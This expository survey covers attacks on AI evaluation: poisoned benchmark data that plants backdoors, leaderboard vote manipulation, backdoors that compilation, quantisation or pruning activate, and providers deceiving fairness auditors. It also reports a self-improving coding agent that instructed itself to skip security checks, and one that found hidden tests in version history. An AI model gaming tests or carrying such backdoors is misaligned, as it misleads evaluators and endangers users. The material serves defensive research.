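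Benchmarks influence training as well as measurement. Many come with a training split, a set of practice examples similar to the test questions. Other suppliers offer separate datasets that promise a higher score. The test questions themselves also end up in training data, sometimes by accident. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's coding problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification code. The problems come from public code repositories, so they could enter training data without anyone planting them there. An attacker who had written the questions would probably have gotten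 them into the same models' training data.

### A higher score and a working backdoor

An ordinary backdoor attack, such as BadNets, only has to leave the test score about where it was. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, set a harder goal. Their poisoned data must also raise the score, so that developers want to use it. The attack succeeds if

Score(tuned model, B) − Score(original model, B) > 0

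and the tuned model has a high attack success rate on T. Here B is the benchmark and T is a set of triggered inputs that the developer never sees.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks:

- **MMLU**, a multiple-choice exam. The trigger is a pair of brackets around each option letter, and the backdoor makes the model choose option A.
- **TweetEval Sentiment**, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative. The trigger is any text about AI, and the model calls it negative.
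- **FalseReject**, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The trigger is a request about preventing self-harm or making drug use less dangerous, and the model refuses to help.

In the last two tasks the trigger is a topic, so ordinary users would activate the backdoor without any help from the attacker.

The poisoning rates were 5%, 10% and 2% respectively (1,000, 1,000 and 266 examples). The five scenarios differ in which data the attacker controls and what the developer trains on. The ranges below cover all three tasks and both models.

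| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Gain in score (percentage points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That training data | 2.28 to 37.26 | 91.67% to 100% |
| Test questions | The test questions | 19.44 to 53.24 | 87.33% to 100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten test questions | 19.16 to 42.76 | 94.33% to 100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten test questions without near-duplicates | 17.48 to 42.12 | 90.33% to 100% |
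| Training data and test questions | That training data | 14.76 to 46.76 | 82.33% to 100% |

The score rose in all 30 configurations, and the attack success rate was never below 82.33%. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they did not measure variation between runs.

### What the developer sees

In the first scenario, the developer starts with the Qwen model, which labels 56.48% of the benchmark's 2,500 tweets correctly, and finds a dataset of 10,000 labelled texts that looks likely to improve its accuracy. A careful developer who read 50 of these texts would find about five texts about AI wrongly labelled "negative". Judgements of tone are subjective, so these could pass for ordinary labelling errors.

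After about two hours of training, the developer runs the benchmark, which the attacker has not touched, and the model scores 73.84%. The developer concludes that the dataset is good, which is correct for ordinary tweets. The test was independent of the supplier, and the model improved on it. But when Wu and colleagues gave the model 300 new texts about AI, none of them negative, it labeled 99.67% of them negative. The developer's mistake is to treat a gain on the benchmark as evidence of how the model handles inputs the benchmark barely covers.

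The gain is weaker evidence than it looks that developers would be tempted to use the poisoned data. For the tweets and the exam, the starting model had received no extra training on the task, so almost any correctly labelled dataset would probably have raised its score. In this scenario, adding more poison reduced the gain, so a developer who compared several suppliers might prefer an honest one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether developers would adopt the data.

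An attacker who also writes the test can fake the gain. In the MMLU version, each question comes with one of four equivalent instructions, and the choice of wording indicates the position of the right answer. The model learns this code from its training data. Qwen then scored 99.18%, compared with 63.60% when the poisoned training data did not include the code and the test was honest. A score of 99% from such a small model ought to make a developer suspicious, though an attacker could presumably avoid this by using a less reliable code. A second benchmark from an unconnected author would expose the trick, because its wording would not contain the code.

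### Rewriting and filtering

Some developers generate new training examples from test questions. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each poisoned question up to four times. They then applied decontamination, which removes training examples that closely resemble test questions. Their filter dropped any paraphrase that scored 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words two texts share in the same order.

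The attack success rate stayed at 90.33% or more. The filter also failed to stop leaked answers from inflating the score, which is its usual purpose. On MMLU, Qwen's score rose from an initial 58.52% to 93.90% after training on the paraphrases and 93.36% after training on the filtered paraphrases.

Rewriting defeats some triggers but not others. The paraphrasing models kept the brackets and the AI topic almost every time, but they removed all the rare words and nearly all the invisible characters. An attacker who expects rewriting can choose a trigger that is part of the meaning or the answer format. Rewriting may even help such an attacker. With only 1% of the MMLU data poisoned, the attack success rate on Qwen was 56.20% when the developer trained on the original questions and above 92% when the developer trained on paraphrases. This may be because the paraphrases gave the model more varied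 examples.

Two published methods for finding poisoned text also failed. The first flags inputs that a language model predicts poorly. When allowed to flag up to 5% of clean examples by mistake, it caught 2.8% of the MMLU poison and none of the rest. The second flags examples whose answers the trained model still assigns a low probability. Almost all the poisoned examples scored lower on this test than the clean ones, so flagging low scores instead of high ones would have separated the two groups nearly perfectly. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Their result therefore shows only that these filters fail when used as published, not that the poison is hard to detect.

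The attack's success also depends on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the attack success rate reached only 30% on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to rate the attacker's answer higher in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they rarely produced such answers to new prompts.

### From small models to frontier training

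These experiments show that a model can gain both a higher score and a backdoor from the same data, and that neither paraphrasing nor a standard similarity filter separates the two. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models, the most capable of their time. The small models received no further training after the poisoned fine-tuning. The attacker's dataset made up all of the fine-tuning data for the exam and the tweets, and about a tenth of it for FalseReject. A frontier developer would mix the attacker's dataset with far more data and might train the model further afterwards. The pretraining experiments suggest that dilution alone may not help, since the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share, but the behaviours in those experiments were simple. The small models started with scores between about 47% and 63%, while leading models have less room to improve on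 these tasks, so an attacker would need a harder benchmark to tempt a frontier developer.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) provide evidence from a larger model, although their attack does not change its weights. They studied coding agents that test themselves on a benchmark and then rewrite their own instructions or tools to do better. In the poisoned benchmark, the agent had to write programs that fetched data from servers that could not prove their identity, so only programs that skipped the identity check could pass.

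Two of these systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025. In both, the agent gave itself an instruction to skip the check, and then did so in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks in each run. Skipping the check would let an eavesdropper intercept the connection. Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it. The attack failed on a third system until the researchers changed its instructions, which had discouraged improvements aimed at particular tasks. After the change, the attack worked with a Qwen model but still failed with Sonnet 4.5. The agent's design therefore mattered at least as much as the model's strength.

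Further rounds of self-improvement on the clean benchmark did not remove the bad instruction, and neither did a general security benchmark. A benchmark built with knowledge of the poison removed it completely in one system and partly in the other two. The agent's instructions are readable text, though, so a human reviewer could find this backdoor far more easily than one in a model's weights.

### Leaderboards that spread malicious models

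An attacker can bypass the developer and publish a poisoned model, but then has to persuade people to download it. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, propose using leaderboards for this. Users do download models from strangers. In May 2025, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini uploaded by an individual had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as Microsoft's own 316,000.

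Their method fine-tunes a model to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

L = c₁ × L(poison) + c₂ × L(utility) + c₃ × L(benchmark) + c₄ × L(recognition).

The first term trains the model in the malicious behaviour, and the second preserves its general quality. The third fits the model to the public test questions. The attacker can use it to aim for a chosen rank, since a perfect score might attract attention. The fourth makes the model's answers easy for the attacker to recognise, which matters on leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. The attacker sets each term's weight to suit the leaderboard.

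Suri and colleagues tried this on four kinds of model, with attack success rates from 83.0% to 98.7%. A language model rose from 59th to 27th on a leaderboard for answering science questions, while inserting a phishing link into 89.9% of its summaries of product reviews. The attack used 100 poisoned examples and the benchmark's 198 public questions. A document search model rose from 57th to 26th, and an image generator rose from sixth to fourth on a leaderboard the researchers assembled. A speech model fell from 15th to 20th on a leaderboard whose reference recordings are secret. The researchers calculated these ranks without submitting any malicious model, so they did not test whether 27th place would attract many users.

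On voting leaderboards, users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Suri and colleagues trained their language model to start certain answers with a harmless phrase such as "product summary:". In simulations with 13 language models, they could use the phrase to recognise their own model almost without error, which would have allowed them to vote for it.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses records from Chatbot Arena, the leading voting-based leaderboard, to estimate how many votes an attacker would need. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place would take 322 votes, and moving it to first would take 3,127. Because the site picks models at random, casting those 3,127 votes would take about 206,000 queries. Without defences, the main expense would be about $440 for a program that recognises the target model's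 answers, and an attacker who could build a recognisable phrase into those answers would not need the program. The site already had bot detection and was adding logins and puzzles that are hard for bots. Its operators knew of no real attempt at manipulation.

Newer work shows that an attacker can also gain from votes that do not involve the target model. These sites usually assume that model A beats model B with probability

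e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two models' scores. They fit all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals can change the rank of a third model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, applied this to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. By adding up to 10,000 votes, they moved models up by as many as 20 places.

Attackers could also raise a model by up to 15 places with honest votes, by asking questions that suited it. One model rose from 46th to 32nd on prompts in Scots. Another attack raised a model by 45 places by combining chosen prompts with extra copies of a rival that the model usually beats. A search for dishonest voters would miss the chosen prompts, though weighting each language or subject equally might limit their effect. Larger leaderboards are harder to move, but only roughly in proportion to their size. Adding 10% to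 a leaderboard with five million votes would take 500,000 extra votes.

### Private test sets

Keeping the test questions private would stop many of these attacks. OpenAI calls for more privately written benchmarks. Suri and colleagues suggest publishing a small part of each benchmark, holding back another part to catch developers who trained on the public questions, and letting only trusted auditors see the rest. This would block the three BenchDoor scenarios in which the developer trains on test questions or paraphrases of them, and prevent an attacker from fitting a model to the questions before submitting it.

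Keeping a benchmark secret does not protect a developer who trains on someone else's poisoned dataset. The developer needs only a score, and a private benchmark would show the same real improvement on ordinary inputs as a public one. Secrecy also doesn't keep a malicious model off a leaderboard. The poisoned speech model ranked 20th without access to the hidden recordings because it started from a good model.

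Private tests also require more trust in their owner. If the owner supplies training data too, a developer who sees only scores cannot check the questions for a hidden code. Wu and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI, which did not disclose OpenAI's funding until after OpenAI had announced its results. Outsiders had to trust that the test was independent, though this is not evidence of tampering. Anyone can check public questions, such as those in SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI audited 138 of those problems that one of its models often failed, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

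In one of the agent systems that Roesner and Kohno studied, the hidden tests and reference solutions were still in the files' version history, where Sonnet 4.5 found them. The researchers fixed this before their main experiments.

A certifier who relies on a benchmark score should ask who wrote the test and who supplied the training data. If the same party did both, a second test from an independent author can reveal an artificially raised score, though probably not the backdoor.

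## Experiments on models that change when compiled or compressed

Even a genuine score on an independent test applies only to the file tested, and developers seldom deploy that file. A compiler first rewrites the network for a particular chip, merging and reordering calculations to make them faster. Developers may also quantise the weights, storing each one in fewer bits, or prune the network, setting the weights that seem least important to zero. Most developers expect these steps to change the network's answers little. But an attacker can prepare a model that becomes malicious when an uncompromised tool converts it, or can tamper with the tool.

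### Thompson's compiler

An older form of the problem concerns ordinary software. A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and can read, into machine code, which hardly anyone reads. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a secret extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations when translating it. Because programmers used each version of the compiler to build the next, every new version would contain both. Thompson could then restore the original source code, and the login program would still accept the extra password, "with no trace in source anywhere".

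Inspecting source code does not guarantee that the program built from it is trustworthy. Thompson added that the same trick would work in other programs that process programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. For a neural network, the weights and design correspond to the source code. Clifford and colleagues cite Thompson's lecture as the precedent for their backdoored compiler.

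### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the compiler need not be malicious. The attacker publishes a model, and the victim tests it, compiles it with official software and deploys the result. The attacker wants the model to classify inputs correctly before compilation, whether or not they contain the trigger. After compilation, it should still classify ordinary inputs correctly but give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present.

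The attack exploits the same rounding differences as the networks described earlier that detect the order of operations. In one small model, the compiler turned ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2. When the researchers compiled three image classifiers that had not been attacked, the outputs always changed by less than one part in a million, and the predicted label stayed the same on all 100 test images. The attack makes a difference of this size determine whether certain neurons activate, but only when the trigger is present.

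The experiments covered six image classifiers and three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100% in all 36 combinations. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors gave the attacked models, before compilation, scores similar to those of clean models. The attacked models were between about 0.3 and 3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, which a buyer could notice only with a clean model for comparison.

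The attacker can also target a single setting. One model had an attack success rate of 99.79% when PyTorch's compiler built it for the GPU, and about 10.8%, close to chance, in the other five settings. A certifier who tested only a version compiled for the CPU would have missed the backdoor.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, none of them known to have been attacked. In 31 of them they found "natural triggers", patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original at least 80% of the time. This is limited evidence of danger, because the researchers started from images on which a model's two leading classes were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could tip the result. They also did not show that anyone could choose the new answer. The triggers were large. In one example about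 25,000 pixels could vary freely, which would leave roughly half of a standard 224-by-224 image fixed. The finding does show that compilation can change the answers of models with no known tampering, even though random tests had suggested otherwise.

### Rounding a weight

Quantisation makes much larger changes than compilation, because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values and an 8-bit weight only 256. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, and part of the road-sign classifier measures how clearly an image shows a white square, as a number x from 0 to 1. Two connections carry x to the score for "speed limit", and the network answers "speed limit" if their total exceeds 0.35.

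| | Weights before | Total before | Weights after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.32x | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.3x |
| Model B | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.32x | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4x |

Before rounding, neither model can reach 0.35 and both give the same answer on every image, so no test of those answers could tell them apart. After rounding, model B classifies any sign with a clear white square (x above 0.875) as a speed limit.

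Many full-precision models round to the same quantised one, because nearby weights such as 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2. An attacker therefore needs to find only one harmless-looking model that rounds to a harmful one. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this attack on GGUF, a family of formats for running language models on personal computers. GGUF is harder to attack than simple rounding because the converter adjusts the permitted values to suit each block of weights, so the attacker can only estimate which changes will survive. These estimates were accurate enough for the attack to work on three language models, where quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points and the rate of answers containing the attacker's chosen content by up to 85.0 points. The prompt needs no trigger, since quantisation itself activates the harmful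 behaviour.

An attacker could publish a single model that misbehaves when converted to any of nine GGUF formats. Conversion takes some computing power, so volunteers often do it and upload the results. Hugging Face held more than 70,000 such models. An honest volunteer could therefore distribute a malicious model that neither they nor the original model's testers had seen misbehave.

### Pruning

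Attackers can exploit pruning in a similar way, because they can predict fairly well which weights a pruning program will delete. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built language models in which a small set of weights cancelled out a harmful behaviour stored in the others. Pruning removed most of the cancelling weights, which left the harmful behaviour active.

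The researchers tested five models with the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The paper's main results cover three of the models. Before pruning, the attacked versions of these three complied with 2.0% to 9.3% of harmful requests. The attacked Llama model, at 2.0%, looked safer than the original, which complied with 7.3%. After one method, Wanda, removed half the weights, the three attacked models complied with 80.7% to 93.0%. Versions built to refuse harmless requests refused about 2% or less of them before pruning and more than 97% afterward.

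The attack's success varied more with another method, SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it deletes. In one configuration, the attacked Llama model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests after pruning, barely more than the 18.7% for an unattacked Llama model pruned the same way. The attacker does not control which pruning method the user picks, so the highest success rates overstate what an attacker could reliably achieve.

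### Backdoors that the quantisation tool adds

In all these attacks, somebody tampers with the model and the conversion tool is honest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, reversed this. Their attacker alters the code that rounds the weights and never touches the training. For a step size s, a quantised weight is

s × (⌊w/s⌋ + r),

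where ⌊w/s⌋ is w/s rounded down to a whole number, and r is 0 to round down or 1 to round up. Ordinary rounding picks the nearer value. The attack picks r for some weights so as to strengthen a backdoor, and for the rest so as to preserve accuracy. In the road-sign example, a tool that rounded model A's 0.12 up to 0.2 would give A the same total as B, 0.4x, so an honest model would acquire the backdoor.

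Choosing the further value is not suspicious in itself, because some legitimate tools do it to keep a layer's output accurate. The attack also needs little data, using the small set of unlabelled examples that users normally supply to such tools (512 or 1,024 images in these tests).

At 4 bits, the attack succeeded between 78.5% and 100% of the time on nine combinations of image model and dataset, and accuracy fell by at most 1.87 percentage points compared with ordinary quantisation. At 8 bits, the permitted values are much closer together, so rounding a value up or down matters less, and the results were uneven. The attack succeeded only 35.1% of the time on one ResNet-18 model. On another it succeeded 95.3% of the time, but accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, which any test would reveal. On a vision transformer, the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time on all three datasets,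 and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

The detector Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine models, but none after the researchers designed the triggers to evade it. They suggest that a defender who has the original weights could compare them with the rounded ones and look for suspicious differences. This would be easy if the developer had specified rounding to the nearest value, because no weight should then move by more than half a rounding step unless it lies outside the permitted range. If the tool is allowed to round either up or down, the defender would have to judge whether the pattern of rounding suggests tampering.

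### Detectors that fail on quantised models

Quantisation can also hide an ordinary backdoor that was active from the start. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and one on German road signs, each with a backdoor triggered by a white square, and ran five detectors on each. At full precision, the detectors found the backdoor in two of the ten tests. At 8 bits, they found it in none, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

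Neural Cleanse made both of the successful detections, and the other four methods failed even at full precision. The fall from 20% to 0% therefore reflects only one detector's results on two networks. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the network assign any image to a given class, and flags a class that needs an unusually small one. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's class needed a pattern of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit version, the search returned 27.9 for every class.

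Pandey and Ye attribute this to the uneven surface that quantised weights create for the search. The identical results for ten classes suggest a simpler explanation, that the search received no useful information from the network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that current tools do not directly support the gradient calculations such detectors need on quantised models. If that is the cause, converting the stored weights back to ordinary numbers before the scan might restore detection. The 4-bit tests, which simulated the rounding in ordinary arithmetic, give this idea some support. Neural Cleanse still caught the road-sign backdoor in those tests, but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

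### Testing the model that runs

A certificate should therefore be based on tests of the converted model, in the number format and on the hardware that users will have. Pandey and Ye recommend testing the deployed configuration and also running detectors before quantisation. Certifiers need both because a scan at full precision can find an ordinary backdoor that quantisation would hide from the detector, but it cannot find one that becomes active only after conversion.

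Retesting works best against the attacks on language models, where the harmful behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. A model that starts refusing 97% of harmless requests after pruning would fail almost any test. Retesting works much less well when the backdoor also needs a trigger in the input. The compiled classifiers of Chen, Peng and colleagues would have passed an accuracy test in every setting, and a comparison with the original models on ordinary images would have shown almost perfect agreement.

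The amount of testing grows with the number of versions. A developer who offers nine number formats for six combinations of compiler and chip has 54 versions to test, and any compiler update could change them all. Testing every version is feasible for a small image classifier. For a language model that needs long safety evaluations, it is more realistic to certify a few versions and state that the certificate covers no others. That would exclude most conversions by volunteers, who would have to test their own. Reproducible builds, in which independent parties repeat a conversion and compare the files, could expose a tampered tool. They would not expose a backdoor that an untampered tool activates, because every party's file would contain it.

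### Limiting what conversion can change

Some defences try to make the conversion safe. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) measures how far quantisation moves each weight, shifts the original weights some distance in the opposite direction, and then quantises again. In model B, rounding raises each weight by 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.20. Lowering each original weight by half that amount gives 0.14, which rounds to 0.1, so the total becomes 0.2x and the backdoor disappears. The same correction changes model A's 0.12 to 0.13, which still rounds to 0.1, so the honest model is unaffected.

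In tests on image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits, this cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and kept accuracy high. It also suppressed the attacks on language models. The main practical difficulty is choosing the size of the shift. Yang and colleagues say the method needs no triggered examples, but their procedure picks the shift with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy. A defender cannot measure that rate without the trigger. The defence also relies on a trustworthy quantisation tool, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls the rounding.

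Defences against the pruning attack have a similar gap. When the researchers used examples of refused harmful requests to guide SparseGPT's pruning, compliance with such requests fell to 3.7% or less on all three models, but scores on general benchmarks also fell by three to four points. The same examples made little difference with Wanda. A few steps of further training on refusals also removed the behaviour, but the user has to know what kind of behaviour to train against.

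A mathematical guarantee would avoid having to guess the attacker's aim. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that converting a model cannot change its answer on a given input as long as

m > √2 × L × d.

Here m is the winning class's lead on that input, d is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, and L is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change. The result covers any kind of compression, including low-rank approximation, which replaces a table of weights with a simpler one. Evans and Tanner show that low-rank approximation can also activate backdoors.

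The condition is hard for large networks to meet. If conversion moves each of a million weights by only 0.001, d is 1, so with an L of 10 the winning class would need a lead of more than 14. The guarantee also applies to one input at a time, so a certifier can check it for every image in the test set, but not for a triggered image that only the attacker has.

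## Experiments on audits of manipulated models

An auditor who tests the converted model on the right hardware still relies on the company that provides access to it. A dishonest company can give the auditor answers that its customers would not get. Even if the company is honest, an insider or intruder may have altered the model, and the auditor must then find a behaviour that the company may not know about. Methods that expose a dishonest company do little to find a hidden trigger, so the two situations need different defences.

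### Giving the auditor different answers

Most experiments on providers that deceive auditors concern fairness, which is easy to measure. For example, an auditor submits applications from two groups of people to a model that grants or refuses loans, and compares the approval rates. Regulators usually announce such audits, and platforms often answer them through a separate interface. The provider can connect that interface to a fairer model than the one its customers use, or change a few of the model's answers.

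*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a searchable public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators would have seen fewer scams even though Meta had not introduced systematic checks.

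Very few false answers are enough to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the auditor submits 100 applications from each group, and the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. The gap is 15 percentage points and the rules permit 10. If the provider turns five refusals in the second group into approvals, that group's rate rises to 50% and the model passes. The provider has changed only 2.5% of its answers. In general, the number of changes is at least

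m = (d − ε) × n,

where d is the true gap, ε the permitted gap, and n the size of the smaller group. Unequal groups make cheating easier. If the second group had only 20 members, one changed answer would do.

The auditor can include queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from using the public service. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes the answer to a canary, the auditor knows it has cheated. If the auditor has ten canaries and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the probability of catching a provider that changes five of 200 answers is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.025)^10, or about 18%.

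### Why flexible models are hard to audit

A provider can also answer every audit query truthfully and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that can switch models as long as the new one gives the same answers to the queries the auditor has already sent, so repeating those queries would not reveal the switch.

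They proved that if the platform's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling, because the answers the auditor has seen put no limit on the others. The gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Querying a share s₁ of one group and s₂ of the other narrows the range to 2 − (s₁ + s₂). For example, checking a tenth of each group narrows it only to 1.8.

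Real models are less flexible than this, so the researchers tested four common types on three datasets, with 500 combinations of settings. In most cases, the settings that made a model hardest to audit reduced its accuracy by less than 1% compared with the most accurate settings. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on a dataset of only 395 students.

The researchers conclude that platforms can evade audits with little loss of accuracy, but this goes further than their evidence, because they measured the accuracy of ordinary models with hard-to-audit settings, not of models that had switched to unfair decisions. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings were also easy to audit. A platform in this framework must declare its type of model in advance, so a regulator could ask why it had chosen one that was less accurate and harder to audit.

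### Choosing a convenient model from many honest ones

A provider can mislead an auditor through its choice of model, even if it never changes an answer or switches models. Models with nearly equal accuracy often disagree about individual cases. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. In hard manipulation, the developer trains a model and then edits its weights. In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models honestly and keeps the one that gives a desired answer.

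Hard manipulation works because the final score of many models is a weighted sum of internal features. Suppose applicant A has the features (1, 1) and applicant B has (1, 0). Raising the second weight by 2 raises A's score by 2 and leaves B's unchanged. Chou and colleagues prove that a developer can change any one person's score this way without changing anyone else's, if the model has enough independent features. Roughly, it needs at least as many adjustable weights as people in the data.

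In experiments on four standard datasets, researchers could edit a model to reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one, while keeping its error within 1% of the best model's. An auditor who can only query the model would miss the edit, but one who has the training data and code would find it, because running the code produces the unedited model.

That check doesn't work against soft manipulation, because the disclosed code does produce the disclosed model and the developer simply doesn't disclose the models it discarded. To measure how much a developer could gain, Chou and colleagues trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, varying the type of model, its settings, the data cleaning and the random seed. They counted the people for whom at least one model with an error within 1% of the best gave the opposite decision. A stricter version also required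 the models to score well on other measures, including the ratio of favourable decisions between groups.

| Decision | Reversible, one error measure | Reversible, several measures |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Risk of rearrest | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German consumer credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Each reversal may need a different model, so no single model reversed 48.5% of the credit decisions. The method would be most useful to a company in a dispute about one person or one event. It can also shift overall estimates. The researchers' reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. Models whose error was within 1% of the reference model's gave estimates from −11% to 48%, and the stricter test narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. A company facing a claim for climate damages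 would have reason to prefer the lower figures.

The deception can happen without anyone intending it. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told to improve some measure could run the same search while its developer pays little attention.

### Comparing sources and registering plans

An auditor can look for false answers by comparing the audit interface with a source that the provider has not tailored to the audit, such as the public website. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that a second source is essential. If the provider has adjusted the audit interface's answers to meet the fairness threshold, an auditor who sees only that interface cannot detect the adjustment, no matter how many queries they make.

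The two sources seldom match exactly. In the researchers' example, the audit interface records an applicant's gender, but the public form contains only a name. The auditor guesses gender from the last letter of the first name and is right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor accuses the provider only if there are clearly more than that.

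The researchers simulated a provider that hid a strong bias against women by turning 32% of its refusals of women into approvals. An auditor that used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time. More comparisons raise the detection rate but leave fewer queries for measuring fairness. The auditor must also get the error rate of the guesses from an independent source, such as a census, because a provider that supplied it could exaggerate it until the extra mismatches looked normal. The method also fails if the provider recognises the auditor on the public website.

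Comparing sources does not expose soft manipulation, because the company may use the chosen model for everyone. Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which clinical trials already use. Before training, the developer records which models it will try and how it will choose among them, and the auditor later checks that the final model follows from the plan. This takes little effort for a single analysis. For products that change constantly, the researchers suggest keeping dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the model that made it.

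A developer could get around pre-registration by privately searching for a convenient model and then registering a plan that leads to it. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the random seed or the data split after the developer has registered the plan.

Chou and colleagues also tested Reconcile, an algorithm that takes two disagreeing models and uses observed outcomes to correct them. It settled most disagreements, but a decision was more likely to end up reversed if the second model had been chosen to reverse it than if that model had been picked at random. On the German credit data, the decision ended up reversed in 41.9% of cases with a chosen model, compared with 19.9% with a random one. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many of the random models agreed with the original decision from the start.

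### Hiding the audit queries

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider cannot tell which of its answers the auditor will use. It has three steps:

1. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
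3. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, through a method called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted selection, and the provider combines it with the whole database without learning which entry the auditor wanted.

Suppose the loan auditor now draws a random sample of 100 from 1,000 candidates in each group. To reduce the gap across all the candidates from 15 points to 10, the provider must change 50 answers, up from five. Even then it would pass only about half the time, because the gap in the sample may be larger or smaller than the gap among all the candidates. If it changed 150 answers and removed the gap, it would pass nearly nine times in ten.

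Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes

m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the sample and N its size among the candidates. They present this as the effort that cheating requires. But the theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient, and a provider might pass with fewer. The formula is also of little use for small samples. With groups of 100 and a 95% chance of passing, the square root is about 0.30, so the provider would have to bring the gap below zero.

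The chance that canaries catch a provider depends on the share of answers it changes, and 50 out of 2,000 is the same 2.5% as five out of 200. A provider that accepts even odds of passing is therefore no more likely to be caught by a canary than before, even though it changes 50 answers instead of five. The risk rises only if the provider changes more answers to improve its odds of passing. With 150 changes, the chance that ten canaries catch it rises from 18% to 46%.

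The same effect explains the experimental results. The researchers simulated providers that wanted to hide half their gap, in seven settings drawn from three datasets. The oblivious audit roughly doubled the probability of detection. For race in the rearrest data, with 50 canaries, the probability rose from 67.9% to 90.0%. Judging by the reported sample sizes, the formula required an impossible gap in all seven settings, so the researchers assumed that the provider would remove its gap completely, which takes twice as many changes as removing half. In the least favourable setting, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, the probability rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

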